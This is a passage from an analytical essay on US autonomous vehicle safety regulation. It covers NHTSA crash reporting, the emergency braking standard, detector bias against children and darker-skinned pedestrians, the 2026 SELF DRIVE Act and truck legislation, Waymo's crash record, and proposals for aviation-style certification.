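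Chase welcomed the order and pressed NHTSA to publish the results, which it began doing in June 2022. The data tenet would have gone much further, with a standard for recorders in all vehicles and data on near misses and disengagements. The order did not require companies to report how many miles they drove, so no one can calculate a crash rate from its figures, and a company with a hundred reported crashes may be safer than one with ten. The Level 2 figures have another weakness, because some makers receive crash data wirelessly from their cars while others may learn of a crash only from a complaint.

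Still, the order was compulsory, which allowed NHTSA to penalize Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for incomplete reporting. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could not have fined it for the same omission in a voluntary safety report.

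The agency next planned another voluntary program, AV STEP (the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency and Evaluation Program), which it announced in 2023 and formally proposed in January 2025. Companies that joined would submit to independent assessments of their safety work and report more data. In return, they could get exemptions by a new route, much as the carmakers had suggested in 2021. Chase had called an earlier voluntary scheme for sharing test information an "oversight mirage". Unlike that scheme, AV STEP offered companies a real reward for joining, but a careless company that needed no exemption could still stay out.

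### What the braking rule measures

The AEB standard that NHTSA issued in April 2024 is an example of a minimum performance standard. It applies to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, the same limit as in the tenets. Most makers originally had until September 2029 to comply, but NHTSA postponed that deadline in 2026.

In the tests, a car approaches a dummy vehicle or a mannequin and passes only if it doesn't touch the target. The car must avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 50 miles an hour with no help from the driver, and at up to 62 when the driver brakes too weakly. The pedestrian tests go up to 40 miles an hour and include adult mannequins that cross the road, stand in it or walk along it. NHTSA runs some of these tests in daylight and some in darkness, with the headlights on low and high beam. In another test, which NHTSA runs only in daylight, a child mannequin runs out from behind parked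 cars.

Chase had long used AEB as her example of why voluntary promises fail. Her own figures weakened the example over time, because the share of Fiat Chrysler's vehicles with AEB more than tripled in a single year, to 43 percent. By the end of 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, all twenty companies had kept their pledge to install it. Her stronger criticism was that the pledge's performance requirements were "exceptionally weak". The rule specified how well AEB had to work. Carmakers objected that avoiding all contact at the required speeds was not practicable, an objection that engineers can test.

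A regulator would learn rather little about a self-driving car from the rule. The tests take place on a dry, straight road in clear weather, with no cyclists or wheelchair users. They do not check whether a car stops at a red light, gives way when turning, obeys a police officer's hand signals or keeps clear of a fire hose. Braking is always the right response in an AEB test, but ordinary driving may allow several acceptable responses, and braking hard can be the wrong one.

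### Whom the detectors miss

The demand for a vision test rests partly on research into pedestrian detectors, the programs that find people in camera images. For *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern had people label the skin tone of pedestrians in a large collection of street images, then ran several detectors on the images. On average, the detectors were about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin.

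A larger study, by Xinyue Li and colleagues, found a worse problem with children. It tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images, with 20,115 labels for age and 3,513 for skin tone. In the first version, from 2023, the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and dark-skinned people about 7.5 points more often than light-skinned people. The later version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, still reported a 20-point gap for children but put much less emphasis on skin tone, so the finding on children is more secure. The detectors may miss children more often partly because children take up less of the image, but that does not make the misses less dangerous.

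The researchers tested open models rather than detectors in use on the road, because companies do not publish theirs, and scored them on single images. A robotaxi's cameras capture a person in many images in a row, and most robotaxis also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light and depends much less on skin colour. Farrah gave senators the example of a truck that recognised a pedestrian at night from more than 130 metres away, but one success that a company has chosen to publicise does not show how often its trucks fail. The open studies give good reason to test deployed vehicles for these gaps, but they cannot show that any particular vehicle has them.

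A January 2025 report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety shows that such tests are possible. The institute tested the automatic emergency braking of three cars by driving them in the dark towards a mannequin in different clothes. The Honda and the Mazda hit it in more than 80 percent of the runs, and did especially badly when it wore reflective strips like those on roadworkers' clothing. The Subaru avoided it in all but one run. These were driver assistance systems, so the result does not carry over to robotaxis, but it did expose a danger that cars already on sale pose to roadside workers, a group the tenets name.

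### What a vision test could establish

A workable vision test could use the braking rule's method and add people the rule leaves out. NHTSA could drive a car towards mannequins of children, cyclists and wheelchair users, by day and by night, and require it to avoid them all. To check for bias, the agency could change the mannequin's skin tone while keeping the clothes, light and speed the same, which no study of street photographs can do. Because this would test the whole vehicle, it would also fit what the carmakers said they would accept if standards were introduced.

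By 2022, Chase had already dropped the most troublesome words, those about all roads and all weather. The vision test she proposed for trucks that year covered "all people and objects in the operating environment," so a Level 4 vehicle could pass it. She asked for a separate standard to keep each truck within its ODD.

The number of runs limits what any such test can prove. If a car avoids the mannequin in all 300 of 300 runs, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about one percent. A one percent failure rate would be terrible for a car that meets pedestrians all day. Detecting small differences between groups takes even more runs. NHTSA would need roughly 2,300 runs with each skin tone to distinguish reliably between a failure rate of one percent for one and two percent for the other. Simulation could supply that many runs, but the agency would also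 have to show that the simulated car detects pedestrians as the real one does.

So a vision test could catch large failures, such as a car that regularly misses children at dusk, but it could not guarantee that a car is "free of bias". It would also do little about mistakes that come after detection. The Cruise car's worst error was pulling over with a woman trapped underneath it, which a test with a mannequin crossing the road would not have revealed. The tenets cover such failures in a separate standard for what a car does after a crash.

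## 2025 and 2026: the tenets and the drive for faster deployment

The Trump administration that took office in January 2025 wanted more self-driving vehicles on American roads and began removing rules it thought were in the way. DOT announced a new AV framework that April, with themes including safety, innovation and "regulatory barriers", according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*. NHTSA also opened a second exemption programme, meant for demonstrations, to American-built vehicles. It announced that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi business, was the first company to benefit.

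The agency also loosened its crash-reporting order. Since June 2025 companies have had five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash whose only notable result was a towed car. The longer deadline probably does little harm. Dropping those Level 2 crashes is worse, because the data on Level 2 systems were already patchy and the tenets ask for more. Kevin Mullin, a Democrat who represents most of the San Francisco peninsula, complained at the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing *Looking Under the Hood* (2025) that NHTSA was reducing reporting and cutting staff. He said the agency had also ignored requests for more data under the previous administration.

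That same month, the Senate considered budget language that would have withheld certain federal funds from states that regulated artificial intelligence. In *Advocates Urges You to Oppose the AI Moratorium Language*, Chase objected that state AI rules included protections on AVs and that no federal standard set minimum performance requirements for an ADS. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the language.

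### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on a draft bill by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat. The draft had the same name as the 2017 bill. Latta introduced it on 5 February, and the subcommittee advanced it five days later by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive reported that Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually.

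The bill relies on a safety case, a manufacturer's written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Under the draft wording in Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, no state could prohibit "in whole or in part" the manufacture or sale of an ADS "if the manufacturer develops a safety case". The bill would also create a national repository of crash data, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels and other manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

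Consumer and safety groups attacked the draft the day before the January hearing. Advocates did not sign their letter, but Joan Claybrook, the only individual to back the tenets, did. Schmidtke, Brooks, Doroshow and colleagues (2026), in *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice*, objected that manufacturers would keep their safety cases private unless NHTSA subpoenaed them during an investigation. They compared the safety case to a quiz that companies "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". The draft would also have stopped states from demanding video of serious crashes, and it named the ADS as the driver. Since nobody can fine a computer or suspend its licence, the groups wanted the law to name the manufacturer instead.

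Under the tenets' functional safety rule, a maker would also have to show that its vehicle performs reliably, but NHTSA would have to receive and check the evidence. That review matters more than whether the evidence is a safety case or a test. A good safety case can cover things that a track test with a mannequin cannot, such as what remote staff do when a car gets stuck. But if nobody outside the company reads it, it gives the public little more than the old voluntary reports did, and under this bill it would also override state law.

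The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) praised the draft for requiring DOT to complete "crucial rulemakings" on AV design and safety, while Schmidtke and colleagues found no mandate for any rule that would ensure AV safety. Both descriptions could be accurate, since DOT could write rules about mirrors or paperwork without testing how a car drives.

Advocates also faced another attempt to raise the limit on exemptions. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reported that a separate draft by the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would raise it from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. The article misstates the current length of an exemption, so its figures may be unreliable. The vehicle safety bill that Guthrie's committee approved in May contained no major AV provisions. Consumer Reports welcomed the members' agreement on mechanical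 door releases for cars with electronic latches, which came after investigators had linked latch failures to at least 15 deaths.

Truck legislation got further. On 22 May the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with the first federal framework for driverless trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the terms. Despite the title, only the committee had passed the bill. DOT would have two years to write a performance-based standard, under which makers would use a safety case to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a human-driven one. Chase had wanted a licensed driver in every automated truck, but the bill would require a human operator only in trucks with placarded hazardous loads, vehicles that mainly carry children, and any Level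 3 truck.

The bill would also create a committee, with seats for unions and safety advocates, to recommend further rules. Its topics would include how occupants can direct a vehicle to a safe stop and get out, which is very close to the tenets' clumsily worded demand about "manual control".

By late summer the SELF DRIVE Act was still not part of the transport package, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* described passage of a passenger AV law in this Congress as unlikely. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, as AV START did.

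### Fewer design rules, and a first standard for driving

NHTSA could rewrite its own standards without Congress. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement for a foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said the aim was to keep the same braking performance and remove only the "design-restricting elements", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The tenets allow this kind of change.

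Morrison also announced that NHTSA would write rules on how AVs behave on the road. The agency would first ask the public which "behavioral competencies" a vehicle needs, then set tests for them, and it hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In early 2021 Owens had thought nobody could yet write an objective test for an ADS, but five years later his old agency was trying to write one. No other federal step since 2020 has come as close to what the coalition asked for.

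On 30 July NHTSA announced a package that included a three-year, $5 million partnership with A2SCEND, an SAE affiliate, to gather data for the first AV performance standards (*Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The Eno Center reported that Advocates responded the same day, saying the consortium should not replace binding federal requirements made through the usual rulemaking process. The concern is reasonable because a three-year project that starts in mid-2026 ends about six months after Morrison's deadline, so NHTSA will have to either write its rule before the research is complete or miss the deadline. If it misses the deadline, the industry could be left with a voluntary standard and no rule.

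The package also included an exemption that lets Zoox put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service until July 2028. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Zoox had asked for relief from eight standards written with human drivers in mind. The law firm Baker Donelson called the exemption the first for a passenger vehicle with an ADS and no manual controls, and said NHTSA had found the design as safe overall as one that complies with the standards. Less than two weeks later, Moriarty (2026) reported in *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* that Zoox had recalled its software because a robotaxi had driven into smoke at an active emergency scene in Las Vegas.

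None of the eight standards concerns driving into smoke. An ordinary car with a steering wheel and the same software would have needed no exemption. Because Zoox needed one, NHTSA could attach conditions to how it operates. The agency now expects that once it has revised its standards, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". It would then lose the power to set such conditions for robotaxis without manual controls, possibly before any standard for their driving exists. The tenets do not forbid this order of events, but Advocates would surely want the driving standard first.

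NHTSA was worried about emergency scenes before the Las Vegas report. On 8 July it wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders, for example by blocking ambulances or failing to recognise flares and cones. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, noted that the letter set no standard and named no company. Mullin then introduced a bill that would give NHTSA two years to issue minimum performance standards for how AVs support emergency work. It would also require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and make fleets leave a closed-off area within two minutes of an official notice. The bill fits well with the tenets' demands about first responders.

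In a letter of 22 July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, which the coalition would welcome. But he also asked it to lift the limits on deployment and create a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, he promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", more consistent rules and corridors that cross state lines in the national AV strategy he published on 3 September.

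### The braking rule slips

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet the AEB standard. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. The proposal is open for 60 days of comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule.

Morrison said automatic emergency braking "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency also asked for evidence on whether the rule is practicable and on the danger of cars braking for no reason.

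In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) called the extension an unnecessary delay. She found it "particularly confounding" that DOT was speeding up the deployment of AVs, which depend on automatic braking, while giving carmakers more time to make automatic braking work. She added that 90 percent of new cars already had some form of automatic emergency braking.

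That last figure does little to support her case, because the rule is about how well AEB works, and NHTSA's tests suggest that many systems are not good enough. The contrast with AVs is fairer, though not exact, because a robotaxi with lidar can detect objects in the dark far better than a family car with one camera. Her best point is about time, since makers still had almost three years and the test results came from 2025 models. A standard that every car could already pass would not save any lives. If false braking turns out to be a serious problem, NHTSA could fix that part of the rule without moving the whole deadline.

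### Waymo's record

When the coalition wrote the tenets, nobody had enough driverless miles to say much about safety, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now does. In *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, Walford (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The institute also found that the federal system for monitoring AVs needs improvement.

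This analysis, done by an outside body, is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It doesn't show much about deaths, because only a tiny share of crashes are fatal. It also covers only Waymo, so it isn't evidence about Tesla or Zoox.

Vehicles with a good average record can still handle particular situations badly. Claims Journal reported that by July 2026 Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips because its vehicles had driven through construction zones at speed, and that its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

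The tenets' list for the vision test includes construction zones. A test on a closed road might have revealed this problem, but an overall crash rate probably would not have, because cars drive few of their miles in construction zones.

### Delay, state law and motives

The best argument against the coalition is that delay kills people. Nearly 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If driverless cars do crash only about a third as often as human drivers, each year that rules keep them off the road probably leads to avoidable deaths. Delay also limits mobility. The Eno Center reported that at a July 2026 hearing in Washington, DC, some disabled residents supported AVs because rideshare drivers refuse passengers with guide dogs, while others feared that without explicit rules the new services would be just as inaccessible.

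The argument depends on the vehicles being safer and on the rules delaying their deployment. Waymo's vehicles now largely meet the first condition on city streets. Chase wrote in 2025 that Advocates supports "technology verified by independent research", and by that test Waymo has a good claim to her support. In the same statement she called AVs "unproven", which no longer fits Waymo, the leading company, though it may fit its rivals.

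The second condition is weaker, at least for federal rules. Waymo has become the leading US operator of paid robotaxi rides using cars that still have steering wheels and pedals, so neither the exemption limit nor the lack of a new standard has stopped it. A sensible minimum standard would let Waymo's city service continue and keep out a company that performs much worse. The vision test, if applied as worded in 2020, would stop Waymo too, so critics are right to fear that version.

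State law can delay deployment. Washington, DC, for example, still requires a driver in every AV. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) called one set of federal rules a priority, and the Chamber of Commerce warned of a patchwork of state laws. A company that has shown its cars are safe in Phoenix should not have to start again in every state.

Schmidtke and colleagues replied, as Chase had in 2020, that federal law normally displaces state rules only once there is a federal rule to take their place. California's permit rules are among those that could be at risk. In April 2026 the state updated its requirements on data reporting and emergency response, according to the Eno Center. About three months later, NHTSA wrote to developers about emergency scenes. It is unclear whether the SELF DRIVE Act would override such state rules. The draft clause concerns the manufacture and sale of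 vehicles, and a court would have to decide whether a permit condition amounts to a partial prohibition. But if NHTSA adopts a binding standard for how AVs drive, as the coalition asks, existing law will displace different state standards on the same aspects of performance, without any new act of Congress. The tenets' two main requests, strong federal standards and broad local control, will then begin to conflict.

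Critics also question the coalition's motives. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, called the industry that profits from injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Unions also have an obvious interest. The Teamsters sued California in summer 2026 over its new rules for driverless trucks, arguing that the state had not properly analysed their economic costs and harm to people.

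This criticism has some merit. The January letter spends several paragraphs on forced arbitration, and the tenets want problems for workers dealt with before broad deployment, which would delay even a perfectly safe car. Saving drivers' jobs is a legitimate aim, but it isn't a safety argument, and the coalition would be more convincing if it kept the two apart. Waymo and Tesla also gain from the policies they support, and neither side's interests are evidence of whether a car can recognise a construction zone. The title of Walford's (2026) article, *Ralph Nader to Uber*, gives Nader's answer to the industry, which is that a company whose technology is safe should prove it in court. Lawsuits can compensate victims and expose bad designs, but like recalls they usually begin after someone has been hurt.

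### Certification on the aviation model

In 2026, Families for Safe Streets, a group of crash victims and bereaved relatives that had signed the tenets, went further and called for the government to certify AVs in stages, as it does aircraft. In *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Conner (2026) accepted the industry's main claim about the technology's promise, but pointed out that commercial aviation has almost no passenger deaths a year. He attributed the difference to what leaders decide is "safe enough".

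The tenets would keep self-certification but have NHTSA check it more closely. Aviation-style certification would require government approval first, and a company would have to qualify for each wider use of its vehicles. California already does something similar, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial service.

The tenets leave open how to set a pass mark for a technology that is still changing. Approving deployment in stages would help. For example, a regulator could allow a small fleet on city streets, study its record, and require new evidence before allowing it onto freeways. Waymo's experience that year suggests that the move to freeways is the right point for this check.

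Conner's comparison overstates the effect of regulation, since airliners also have professional crews and air traffic control and do not have to avoid children on bicycles. Certification can also fail. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing's own staff when it approved the 737 MAX, and two crashes of that aircraft later killed 346 people. NHTSA has far less experience approving products before sale and would need many more engineers to do it well.
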